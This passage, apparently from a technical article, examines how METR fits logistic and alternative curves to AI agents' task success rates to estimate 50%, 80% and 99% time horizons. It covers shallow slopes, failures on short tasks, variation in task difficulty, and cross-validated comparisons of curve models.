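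Errors in the tasks set another limit. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible or wrongly scored, an agent that solved every sound task would score 98 percent at every length, so its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Kwa therefore says the error rate must be far below 1 percent. In TH1.1, one faulty task among the 66 in SWAA would limit a perfect agent to 98.5 percent on that part of the suite.

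Many of the new tasks would also have to be very short, and METR says such tasks are harder to design and to time reliably with people. METR still expects the true 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the others, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. The formula implies this if slopes stay constant, since each horizon is then a fixed fraction of h. But the similarity of the two trends doesn't test whether the logistic curve is right near 99 percent. If agents keep failing a small share of even the easiest tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons could continue to double while the 99% horizon stays at zero.

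## Why the fitted slopes are shallow

Most of the slopes in METR's recent results are between 0.75 and 1, and the slope for Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.59. Even at a slope of 0.8, an agent that completes 80% of tasks that take a person half an hour would complete 20% of tasks that take a person two working days.

The fitted slopes are shallow partly because agents occasionally fail very short tasks, and log loss gives those failures a large influence on the slope. Most of the remaining effect arises because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for agents, so average success declines gradually with length even if success on each kind of task drops abruptly. The regularisation mistake also flattened the curves until March 2026, and errors in the human times still flatten them.

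### Failures on very short tasks

A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks far shorter than the horizon. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the odds of success on a ten-second task are 4,320 to 1, so the agent should fail about once in 4,300 attempts. Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's 2026 review of its modelling choices, notes that real agents sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy. He also mentions research on human reliability that suggests people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks.

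In Barry's example, the curve predicts 99.9 percent success on a set of tasks and the agent achieves 90 percent. The next table compares this miss with a much larger one in the middle of the scale. The third column shows how much log loss per task the wrong prediction adds compared with a correct prediction of 90 percent.

| Predicted | Observed | Extra log loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
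| 99.9% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.160 |

Log loss penalises the two misses equally, while squared error penalises the second 16 times as much. Minimising log loss will therefore produce a fit with substantial errors on medium and long tasks when this prevents overconfident predictions on short ones.

This effect can be strong. Suppose the agent in the three-task example also attempts a 15-second task and passes 7 of 8 runs. The original curve predicts 99.7 percent success there, so the single failure carries a large penalty, and the best fit changes as follows.

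| Human time | Passed | Original curve | New curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 7 of 8 | 99.7% | 96% |
| 4 minutes | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 72% |
| 16 minutes | 4 of 8 | 50% | 47% |
| 64 minutes | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 23% |

The slope falls from 1.40 to 0.79. The 80% horizon drops from 6.0 to 2.3 minutes, although the agent still passes 87.5% of its runs at 4 minutes. The 50% horizon moves much less, from 16 to 13.5 minutes, because it has results on both sides. If the fit minimised squared error instead, the slope would fall only to 1.37 and the 80% horizon only to 5.8 minutes.

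The effect should grow as agents improve. Suppose an agent fails one in 200 ten-second tasks, however capable it is at longer ones. A logistic curve that passes through 99.5 percent at ten seconds and 50 percent at one hour has a slope of 0.90. If the 50 percent point moves to 12 hours, the slope falls to 0.63. A constant failure rate on very short tasks would make the curves steadily shallower as agents improve, even with no change in how success declines on tasks of several hours. METR fits each curve to all the tasks, so a real agent's slope doesn't depend on just two points.

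### A better record and a shorter horizon

Barry tested how short tasks affect Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizons by counting every run on a task below 15 minutes as a pass and leaving all other results unchanged. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.

These two horizons imply a slope between 0.9 and 1.05 for the new curve, compared with 0.59 for the original. The new curve predicts about 24 percent success on 30-hour tasks, down from 37 percent, even though the agent's performance on long tasks had not changed.

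The paradox arises because TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours. An agent with a 12-hour horizon still has a substantial chance of success on the longest tasks, and there are no longer ones where its failures could keep the right-hand side of the curve low. That side can therefore rise when failures on short tasks flatten the curve.

A small calculation reproduces the effect. A stronger hypothetical agent passes all 8 runs at 4 minutes, 7 of 8 at 16 minutes and 4 of 8 at 64 minutes. The table compares the fits when the agent fails one run of a 15-second task and when it fails none. Both cases are fitted first with only these tasks, then with an added 256-minute task that the agent passes in 1 of 8 runs.

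| Longest task | Passed at 15 seconds | Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 minutes | 7 of 8 | 0.49 | 204 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 64 minutes | 8 of 8 | 1.61 | 62 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 256 minutes | 7 of 8 | 0.79 | 63 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 256 minutes | 8 of 8 | 1.51 | 65 minutes | 26 minutes |

Without the 256-minute task, one failure on a 15-second task more than triples the 50% horizon, to 204 minutes. That is a poor estimate, because the agent passed exactly half its runs at 64 minutes. The flattened curve predicts 64 percent success at 64 minutes, and there are no results from longer tasks to lower that prediction. With the 256-minute task included, the failure barely changes the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is too short in both cases, because adding long tasks doesn't stop the failure from lowering the curve's predicted success on short tasks.

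Real suites contain far more tasks, so one failure matters much less than it does here. But the pattern matches Barry's finding that changing the short tasks substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the end of the suite. The far longer tasks in TH2 should protect the 50% horizon as the 256-minute task does in the example, at least until agents reach the end of that suite too.

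Barry's test doesn't show that all the failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes were careless slips. When Barry left out the SWAA tasks, which take a few seconds, time horizons changed by less than 10 percent. The change should have been larger if failures on those tasks were the main reason for Claude Opus 4.6's shallow slope, so the influential failures are probably on tasks of about 1 to 15 minutes.

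Some of those tasks are harder than their length suggests. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of all 26 agents and found that average difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. An agent that fails a three-minute task may lack the ability to do it, in which case changing the failure to a pass removes evidence of a real weakness. So the test is best read as an upper limit on the effect of slips.

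People can easily mistake a shallow slope for a sign of strength on long tasks. In the forum discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a commenter compares agents' fitted curves with those of the people who attempted METR's tasks. The commenter argues that Claude has more or less caught up with the human slope, and so outperforms people over a much longer range of tasks than other agents do. The commenter also grants that Claude is slightly less reliable than the GPT-5 agents on short tasks. The two observations are related, because lower reliability on short tasks makes a logistic curve shallower. The horizon in the title is more than 800,000 years, and results from tasks of up to 30 hours can't support a comparison anywhere near that length.

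### Tasks of equal length but unequal difficulty

Even an agent that never made careless mistakes would have a fairly shallow curve if human time were an imperfect guide to difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and a steep slope of 2 on tasks of ordinary difficulty. At each length, a third of the tasks are ordinary, a third are as easy for the agent as ordinary tasks one eighth as long, and a third are as hard as ordinary tasks eight times as long.

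| Human time | Easy third | Ordinary third | Hard third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99.9% | 94% | 20% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 98.5% | 50% | 1.5% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 6% | 0.1% | 29% |

Each group's success rate falls steeply at around 8 hours for the easy tasks, 1 hour for the ordinary ones and 8 minutes for the hard ones. Because these falls happen at different task lengths, the average success rate declines slowly. Fitting METR's curve to the three averages gives a slope of 0.66, a third of the slope within each group.

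The 50 percent point stays at one hour because the difficulties in the example are symmetrical, so the extra successes on easy tasks of that length exactly offset the extra failures on hard ones. If a few tasks were extremely hard and none were extremely easy, the midpoint would change as well as the slope.

An approximate formula covers the more realistic case in which difficulties follow a bell curve. Let b be the slope for tasks of equal difficulty. Let s be the standard deviation of difficulty among tasks of the same length, measured in units of the natural logarithm of human time. The slope of the average curve is then about

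β ≈ b / √(1 + 0.39 b²s²).

With s = 0, all tasks of a given length are equally hard and β equals b. With s = 1.6, about two thirds of tasks are within a factor of five of the typical difficulty for their length. If b is 2, the formula gives β ≈ 0.89 for this spread, and the 80% horizon falls from one half of the 50% horizon to a little over one fifth of it.

The formula also limits how steep the average curve can be. Even if an agent passed every task below a certain difficulty and failed every task above it, so that b was infinite, the average slope would be only about 1.6/s. This limit equals 0.8 when s = 2, which means a typical deviation by a factor of about seven. If tasks of equal length vary that much in difficulty, METR's slopes would be shallow even for an agent whose results were completely predictable from each task's true difficulty.

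### Evidence that difficulty varies

The five RE-Bench tasks, which all have a human time of 8 hours, show how a curve can match the average success rate at a given length and still be far off on individual tasks. According to figures in METR's review, Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0, 25, 25, 50 and 100 percent on them. The average is 40 percent, and the agent's fitted curve predicts 41 percent at 8 hours. With only five tasks, agreement this close is partly luck.

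Repeated runs provide broader evidence. If an agent had a 50 percent chance of success on every task near its horizon, and the runs were independent, eight runs on the same task would all pass or all fail only 0.8 percent of the time. That figure would be 43 percent at a success rate of 90 percent, and 92 percent at a success rate of 99 percent.

The curve that METR fitted in 2025 for the GPT-5 agent predicts success rates of about 45 to 58 percent on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. At those rates, eight independent runs per task should all succeed or all fail on roughly 1 percent of these tasks. METR counted such results on about two thirds of them.

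Across all agents and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that runs were unanimous 83 percent of the time, against an expected 60 percent. This gap is narrower because many tasks are much shorter or longer than an agent's horizon, and even independent runs usually agree on those tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows a similar but less extreme pattern on the longest tasks in the suite. Planned Obsolescence counts 19 software tasks with estimated human times above 8 hours. The agent solved four of them reliably, another ten at least once, and five never. Its fitted curve predicts success rates between 37 and 56 percent at these lengths. At those rates, six independent runs per task should produce all passes or all failures on only about one of the 19 tasks.

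These figures show that an agent's chance of success varies widely among tasks of the same length, but they don't show why. Some tasks may be hard for every agent, and some may be easy for one agent but hard for another of similar overall ability. Nguyen and Fithian's most detailed statistical model allows for both. It gives each task a difficulty that all agents share, and adds a correlation between runs by the same agent on the same task, because shared difficulty alone doesn't explain how similar those runs are. Both kinds of variation flatten the success curve, but a better measure of difficulty than human time could remove only the flattening caused by shared difficulty.

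### The dispute over 80% horizons

Jonas Moss argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that unequal difficulty makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. Moss fitted an item response model in which a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of its human time plus a random amount specific to the task. In such a model, an "80% horizon" can mean two things:

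- The typical horizon is the length at which the agent has an 80 percent chance on a task of average difficulty for that length.
- The marginal horizon is the length at which the agent's average success rate is 80 percent over all tasks of that length, easy and hard.

The typical and marginal horizons match at 50 percent but not at 80. In the table of easy, ordinary and hard tasks, the agent has a 94 percent chance of success on an ordinary 15-minute task. An easier task can raise that chance by at most 6 percentage points, while a hard one lowers it by 74, so the average is well below the figure for an ordinary task. The typical 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, while the marginal one is just under 9 minutes.

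Moss considered the marginal horizon more useful than the typical one, since someone handing a task to an agent doesn't usually know whether the task is unusually hard for its length. The marginal horizon also matches the definition of a time horizon as an average over tasks. More controversially, Moss claimed that METR reports something close to the typical horizon, and so greatly overstates what agents can do reliably.

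METR's original 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 15 minutes. Moss's statistical model gave a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. For the best agents in the data, the marginal horizon was around 6 minutes, which Moss admitted sounded short. Moss said the correction would delay forecasts of future capabilities by at most about a year, because it lowers all agents' horizons by a similar factor.

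In a reply to Moss's post, Thomas Kwa of METR said that METR's method is closer to the marginal version. METR never estimates the average difficulty of tasks at a given length, so it can't calculate the typical horizon. The fit near one hour uses every run on every task of about that length, including the hard ones. Barry agreed. A statistical model with a separate difficulty term for each task needs an extra step to average over those difficulties. METR's model has no such term, so the slope it estimates already includes the variation in difficulty.

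The example supports Kwa and Barry. METR's fit to the three averages has a slope of 0.66 and gives an 80% horizon of 7.3 minutes, which is close to the marginal horizon of just under 9 minutes and far from the typical horizon of 30 minutes. The fitted and marginal horizons still differ because an average of logistic curves is not exactly logistic.

Moss conceded that describing METR's approach as measuring the typical horizon was wrong, but did not accept that it measures the marginal one. Moss argued that finding the marginal horizon requires explicitly averaging over the variation in difficulty, and that METR's number doesn't clearly match either definition. This objection has some merit, because METR's method recovers the average success rate only as well as a logistic curve can describe it, but it doesn't justify a tenfold correction.

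There was still a large gap between the numbers. Kwa compared the estimates for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5:

| Estimate | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Moss, typical | about 110 minutes |
| METR, before the March 2026 correction | 42 minutes |
| Moss, marginal | about 5 minutes |

Kwa expected the true marginal horizon to lie between METR's figure and the typical horizon. Unequal task difficulty flattens METR's curve, and errors in the human times flatten it further, so removing those errors should lengthen the 80% horizon. Moss's marginal estimate is far outside the range Kwa expected.

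Barry suggested that Moss had overestimated how much tasks vary in difficulty. Moss used a single term for all the variation among tasks of the same recorded length, including tasks whose human times are only estimates, so an error in an estimate gets counted as a difference in difficulty. Moss's results imply a very wide spread, in which a sizable share of tasks are as hard as tasks 22 times their length. Barry had built a similar statistical model that treated timed and estimated tasks separately, and its marginal 80% horizons for recent agents were about twice as long as METR's.

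METR's corrected curve for Claude Opus 4.5 predicts about 96 percent success on five-minute tasks, while a marginal 80% horizon of 5 minutes implies 80 percent. The gap is large enough that the agent's raw success rate on tasks of about that length would be informative, and checking it is a more direct test than choosing between statistical models. Moss concluded that estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on prior assumptions because the public data has only one recorded time per task.

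### How much of the shallowness is real

Unequal difficulty does flatten the relationship that defines a time horizon. Given only how long a task would take a person, the agent's chance of success declines slowly with length. A steeper curve would overestimate success on short tasks and underestimate it on long ones.

But this part of the slope reflects the suite and its human times as much as the agent. The same agent would have a steeper curve on a suite whose tasks were more alike. The slope is also a poor guide for someone who knows more about a task than its length. In the invented example, the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing a random one-hour task but a 98.5 percent chance of completing one from the easy third. A company that repeatedly gives an agent the same kind of work will often find that the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

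Failures on very short tasks are real too, and a success curve should include them. But fitting a logistic curve to them distorts its predictions at other lengths. A small failure rate on one-minute tasks flattens the curve, which raises predicted success on 30-hour tasks and lowers it on one-hour tasks, though the failures are not evidence for either change.

Unequal difficulty alone would not cause many failures on very short tasks. In the example with three kinds of task, the average success curve is shallow around one hour but still reaches 99.4 percent at one minute. The logistic curve fitted to the three averages predicts only 94 percent at one minute, because a logistic curve with a single slope cannot be both shallow near the horizon and close to 100 percent on very short tasks.

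For most recent agents, slopes of about 0.75 to 1 are plausible as descriptions of average success near the horizon, and the high proportion of unanimous results suggests that they are shallow largely because tasks differ in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6's slope of 0.59 is less plausible. Barry's test raised it to roughly the level of the other agents by changing only results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The test may overcorrect, because some of those failures probably came from hard tasks, but the published curve still probably makes the agent's 50% horizon too long and its 80% horizon too short. Correcting this requires either a curve that can allow for failures on easy tasks without becoming shallow everywhere else, or a slope that depends less on one agent's results.

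## Other curves, and how to choose among them

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR fitted eleven alternative curves to the TH1.1 data to see how much the horizons depend on the standard logistic fit. The table groups them by the problem each is meant to fix.

| Alternative | What changes | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared slope | all agents have the same β | one agent's results determine its slope poorly |
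| Reliability ceiling | every predicted success rate is multiplied by 0.995 | near-certain predictions on very easy tasks |
| Beta-binomial errors, with the ceiling | runs on the same task can go together | the standard fit treats runs as independent |
| Cauchy curve | success approaches 0 and 100 percent much more slowly | near-certain predictions at both ends |
| Weibull survival curve | a lopsided curve replaces the symmetrical one | the same, mainly on short tasks |
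| Least squares (logistic and Cauchy versions) | squared error replaces log loss | the large influence of predictions near 0 or 100 percent |
| Non-parametric fits (four versions) | the data alone determine the shape | any wrong assumption about the shape |

Barry wanted to show the range of defensible results and didn't spend long on each curve, so some may be poorly configured or contain mistakes.

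### Allowing for slips on easy tasks

The reliability ceiling gives an agent a 1 in 200 chance of failing even the easiest task, a figure Barry took loosely from research on human error. The ceiling mainly limits the penalty for a slip. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, one failed run on a ten-second task adds 8.4 to the log loss under the standard curve. With the ceiling it adds 5.3, which is about the most that any single failure can add, so a slip flattens the rest of the curve less. The ceiling helps little if an agent's real slip rate is several percent. It also rules out calculating a horizon for any success rate above 99.5 percent, which the curve never reaches.

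The beta-binomial version also changes how the fit treats repeated runs. It gives the agent a separate chance of success on each task, which varies at random around the curve's prediction p and applies to all the agent's runs on that task. Barry set the variance of this chance to 0.1 × p(1 − p), which gives a correlation of 0.1 between any two runs on the same task. Suppose the curve predicts 90 percent and the agent fails all eight runs. The probability of eight failures is about 1 in 17,000 with this correlation, compared with 1 in 100 million if the runs were independent. One surprising task therefore shifts the curve less.

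A correlation of 0.1 is still much too low to reproduce METR's results. At a predicted success rate of 50 percent, it only raises the chance that eight runs all pass or all fail to 4.5 percent, far below the two thirds that METR counted near GPT-5's horizon.

Least squares keeps the logistic shape and changes only the penalty for errors. In the earlier example, one failed run on a 15-second task hardly changed the slope of the least-squares fit. But squared error is almost the same for predictions of 99 percent and 99.9 percent, so the fit is a poor guide to reliability on short tasks.

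The Cauchy curve replaces the logistic function with

p = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, where x = β(log h − log t).

It is still symmetrical around the horizon, but its tails are extremely thick, so occasional failures on easy tasks and successes on very long ones are only slightly unlikely under this curve.

### Curves from survival analysis

The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long people live or machines run before they fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the simplest model in that field to METR's original results. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that one wrong step ruins the whole attempt, and that the risk of a wrong step is the same for every minute of human time. The chance of success is then

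p = 2^(−t/h).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. The 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

Ord judged by eye that this curve, which has only one number to fit, matched the original data about as well as METR's logistic curve. The constant-risk curve fits later agents less well. It makes the 50% horizon 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but METR's ratios for the six recent agents whose slopes were calculated above range from 4.3 to 10.3.

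Gus Hamilton then fitted the Weibull curve, in which the risk can change as the task goes on:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

With k = 1, this is Ord's curve. If k is below 1, the risk per minute falls over the course of a task. At k = 0.6, it is about one sixth as high after 100 minutes as after one minute. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton found k was below 1 for every agent and typically about 0.6. Ord concluded in February 2026 that the constant-risk hypothesis was probably wrong. For the people who attempted METR's tasks, k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

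A k below 1 could mean that agents recover from their mistakes, or that an agent which survives the start of a task has understood it. As Ord had already pointed out, it could also mean that some tasks carry more risk per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and 4 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 45 percent at one hour and 36 percent at two. If every task carried the same constant risk, the rate would fall from 45 to 20 percent. The average declines more slowly because the successes at two hours come mostly from the easier tasks, even though the risk within each task never changes. METR's tasks do differ widely in difficulty at the same length, so a k below 1 is weak evidence about how agents behave during a task.

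The next table compares the shapes for an agent with a one-hour horizon. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.8, and the Weibull and Cauchy curves have the same 80% horizon as the logistic curve. The constant-risk curve has no second parameter, so it can't be adjusted to match.

| Human time | Constant risk | Logistic | Weibull (k = 0.65) | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 99.8% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 93% |
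| 1 minute | 99% | 96% | 95% | 91% |
| 10.6 minutes | 88% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 25% | 18% | 23% |
| 30 hours | about 0% | 6% | 0.2% | 11% |

Between ten minutes and four hours, the logistic, Weibull and Cauchy curves are hard to tell apart. They differ most where METR has little data or where only a few failures determine the success rate. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible before seeing the data. The 99% horizons from these two curves differ by a factor of about 20. If the logistic curve gives 3 minutes, the Weibull gives about 9 seconds, and the data can't show which is right.

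*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) made a similar comparison on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Exponential decay and METR's logistic method ranked the AI systems in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar length. Either curve is therefore adequate for ranking systems, but this agreement is little help in predicting how often they fail on easy problems.

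### Curves without a formula

Non-parametric methods let the data determine the shape. Barry tried four:

- A rolling average takes the mean success rate of all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.
- Local regression (LOESS) fits a short straight line around each length, using half of the data and giving the nearest tasks the most weight.
- A monotone spline is a smooth curve that can only fall.
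- Isotonic regression also allows only falling curves, but doesn't require them to be smooth. If success rates at four successive lengths were 90, 60, 70 and 20 percent, it would average the two that are out of order and return 90, 65, 65 and 20.

The rolling average and local regression curves can rise as tasks get longer, so they may cross 50% several times or never. When Barry added random errors to the human times, local regression sometimes gave no 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. Isotonic regression produces a curve with flat steps, so a small change in the data can make the horizon jump from one end of a step to the other. The ordinary bootstrap is also unreliable for isotonic fits, so their confidence intervals need other methods.

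*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) nevertheless recommends isotonic regression. On 18 agents, it lowered the average squared error on held-out data from 0.121 to 0.112 and the log loss from 0.376 to 0.368. If related tasks were in both the fitting data and the held-out data, this comparison would favour a flexible curve, because the curve could fit the peculiarities of a task family and then score well on held-out tasks from the same family.

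The isotonic fits gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 3.7 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, while METR's logistic figures are 4.9 hours at 50% and 49 minutes at 80%. The growth trend changed much less. With the isotonic fits, the 50% horizon doubled every 130 days instead of every 121, and the 80% horizon every 111 days instead of every 121.

### How far the estimates move

For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives in METR's review give estimates that span a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of them lower the 50% horizon and raise the 80% horizon. Estimates generally change less for other agents, whose horizons are further from the length of the suite's longest tasks.

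The review reports some of these horizons only after adjusting them for errors in the human times, but it also gives the percentage change. Undoing the adjustment gives the following approximate values.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (standard) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
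| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

Replacing the agent's own slope of 0.59 with the shared slope of about 0.84 makes the largest difference. The ceiling and the Weibull curve move the 50% horizon by less than an hour. All the 50% estimates in the table lie within METR's published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Testing the curves on unseen families

A flexible curve always fits the data it was given at least as well as a simpler curve that it includes as a special case. To compare the curves fairly, Barry used leave-one-family-out cross-validation, which works as follows for GPT-5 and a family called hypothesis_testing:

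1. Remove all of GPT-5's runs on tasks in that family.
2. Fit the curve to its remaining runs.
3. Predict GPT-5's success rate on each task in the missing family.
4. Compare the predictions with the actual results, using both squared error and log loss.

Barry repeated this for every pair of agent and family, and averaged the errors using the same family weights as the standard fit. Removing one task at a time would have been too easy a test, because closely related tasks would have stayed in the data.

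The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best on both measures. Local regression, the Weibull curve, the standard logistic curve and the version with a ceiling came next, with similar scores. Barry had first tried pulling each agent's slope towards the average instead of towards zero. Predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, and an unlimited pull would give every agent the same slope.

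The result suggests that the differences between agents' separate slopes mostly reflect luck on a few tasks. The same may be true of the Weibull curve's k. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low k, given its long 50% horizon and unremarkable 80% horizon, and was puzzled that the estimate was close to other agents'.

Barry's test gives the shared slope an advantage, because when it removes GPT-5's runs on a family, other agents' runs on that family still influence the shared slope. The advantage is probably small, since those runs affect only that one number. Nguyen and Fithian avoided it by holding out each family for all agents at once, and the shared slope still beat separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures.

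METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had also found evidence for a common slope. On METR's original suite, weak and strong systems had similar slopes, averaging about 0.6 per doubling of task length, or 0.87 in natural logarithms. The researchers used that average for benchmarks that publish only an overall score, because one score can't determine both a horizon and a slope. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gave horizons within 25 percent of those from the full method.

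The shortcut fails when the borrowed slope is wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the true slope is much steeper than 0.6 per doubling, so the shortcut greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, slopes became shallower as systems approached the maximum score, so no common slope would fit them all. A shared slope therefore needs checking on each new suite.

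### One flexible curve for all agents

METR had tried giving each agent its own spline, and this didn't improve predictions. Nguyen and Fithian reasoned that a flexible shape might help if all agents shared it. Their Model 1 is

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t).

Each agent has its own ability α, but all 26 agents share the slope β and the function f, which converts human time into difficulty. The function is a monotone spline with four interior knots, the points where its pieces join. If f were a straight line, Model 1 would be the two statisticians' baseline, a logistic curve with a shared slope.

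The fitted f is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A made-up f illustrates how large the effect can be. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only half a unit in total. If an agent with a 2-minute horizon improves by half a unit, its horizon rises to 30 minutes. The same improvement raises a one-hour horizon to only 85 minutes.

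Success rates barely change for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, so a horizon in that range is hard to estimate. A few extra passes can move the 50% point a long way. The same is true of 80% horizons, such as the 15 minutes METR originally estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The flat stretch may reflect the choice of tasks in the suite more than it reflects AI ability. It starts just above the task length where METR's SWAA tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin. The shortest HCAST tasks may be unusually hard for their length, for example because they require an agent to use tools instead of giving a single answer. A suite with other short tasks might produce a different curve.

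### A model that estimates each task's difficulty

Model 1 still gives all tasks of the same length the same difficulty. Model 2, also by Nguyen and Fithian, is an item response model in which each task has its own difficulty θ:

log-odds of success = α − βθ

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect makes all the tasks in a family harder or easier than their length suggests, and the task effect does the same for a single task. Both follow bell curves centered on zero, whose widths can change with task length. Because the family effect accounts for the similarity of related tasks, the fit doesn't need METR's 1/√n weights.

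Like Barry's beta-binomial version, Model 2 also includes a correlation between runs by one agent on the same task, but it estimates the strength of that correlation from the data. The stronger the correlation, the less extra information the model gets from repeated runs.

The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the task difficulties from all the agents' results, given the current f, and improving f and the other parameters using those difficulties. An agent's success curve gives its chance of success at each task length, averaged over the difficulties that a new task of that length might have. The 80% horizon from Model 2 is therefore the marginal horizon that Moss and METR disagreed about, calculated by the explicit averaging that Moss asked for.

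The model also estimates the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks. Plotting these estimates against human time shows that human time predicts difficulty well over the whole suite, but not among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes.

### Twelve scores over five folds

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups of about equal size, known as folds. They fitted each statistical model to four folds and scored its predictions on the fifth, until every fold had served as the test. They used four scores:

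- log loss
- the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail)
- an elementary score for the 50% horizon
- an elementary score for the 80% horizon

An elementary score measures only how well the horizon is placed, not how well the rest of the curve fits. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 points for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer task. If the agent's true success rate at some task length is 90 percent, the average penalty per run is 0.08 points (0.1 × 0.8) when the horizon is above that length and 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2) when it is below. At a true success rate of 70 percent, the penalties are 0.24 and 0.14. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the horizon is set at the length where the success rate passes 80 percent. Because such scores are noisy,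 the two statisticians averaged them over success rates from 45 to 55 percent and from 75 to 85 percent.

They calculated each score with three sets of weights: one counted every task equally, one counted every family equally, and one was METR's compromise between the two. Models 1 and 2 both beat the shared-slope baseline on all 12 resulting measures.

Twelve wins are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the measures use the same results and tend to move together. The Brier score, for example, is an average of elementary scores over all success rates. Most of the improvement comes from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian single out six such agents from the era of GPT-4, which has a horizon of about 4 minutes by METR's method. Their 50% horizons change substantially, and some move outside METR's 95% intervals. This can happen because those intervals cover how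 a logistic estimate varies from sample to sample, but not the error from using a curve with the wrong shape.

For most individual agents, the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the new models comes from the pooled results. For the strongest agents, the baseline and both new models give nearly the same curve. Modeling the flat stretch therefore changes estimates of past AI progress more than estimates of current capabilities.

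All these comparisons used TH1.1, so they can't show which curve suits the far longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues presented with TH2 in November 2026. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again or become steeper, and a fit that assumes a straight line would not reveal either.

### What METR's chart measures

Model 2 estimates a time horizon and an ability α, which has no natural unit, for each agent. Either could be used to chart AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities with a straight line to match the logarithms of METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities matched almost exactly (R² = 0.996), while Model 2's own time horizons were visibly further from METR's.

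The horizons on the chart span many doublings, so the two series can differ somewhat even with this R². If the horizons' standard deviation is about four doublings, the typical gap between the two series is a quarter of a doubling, or 19 percent, which is small compared with METR's confidence intervals.

This is probably because METR's fit uses an agent's results on every task, from a few seconds to 30 hours long. The flat stretch covers a limited part of that range, so assuming a straight line has little effect on how agents are ranked or spaced. It does affect how ability is converted into minutes, because METR's method uses a constant rate, whereas under Model 2 the rate changes sharply between 2 and 30 minutes.

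The chart is therefore a very good record of overall ability on METR's suite, and its steady upward trend doesn't depend on the logistic assumption. The values on its vertical axis are less exact. For an agent of the GPT-4 era, "4 minutes" is better read as a score than as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The literal reading is more accurate for recent agents, because their horizons are well above the flat stretch.

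Nguyen and Fithian's conclusions depend on three assumptions that they state but don't test: that METR's tasks are representative of the work people care about, that one ability per agent and one difficulty per task are enough, and that the human times are accurate. An error in the human times could itself bend f.

### Which curve for which purpose

The standard logistic curve with separate slopes is the right choice for reproducing or extending METR's published series, because METR uses it for the headline figures on TH1.1. Results from a different curve would mix changes in method with changes in capability.

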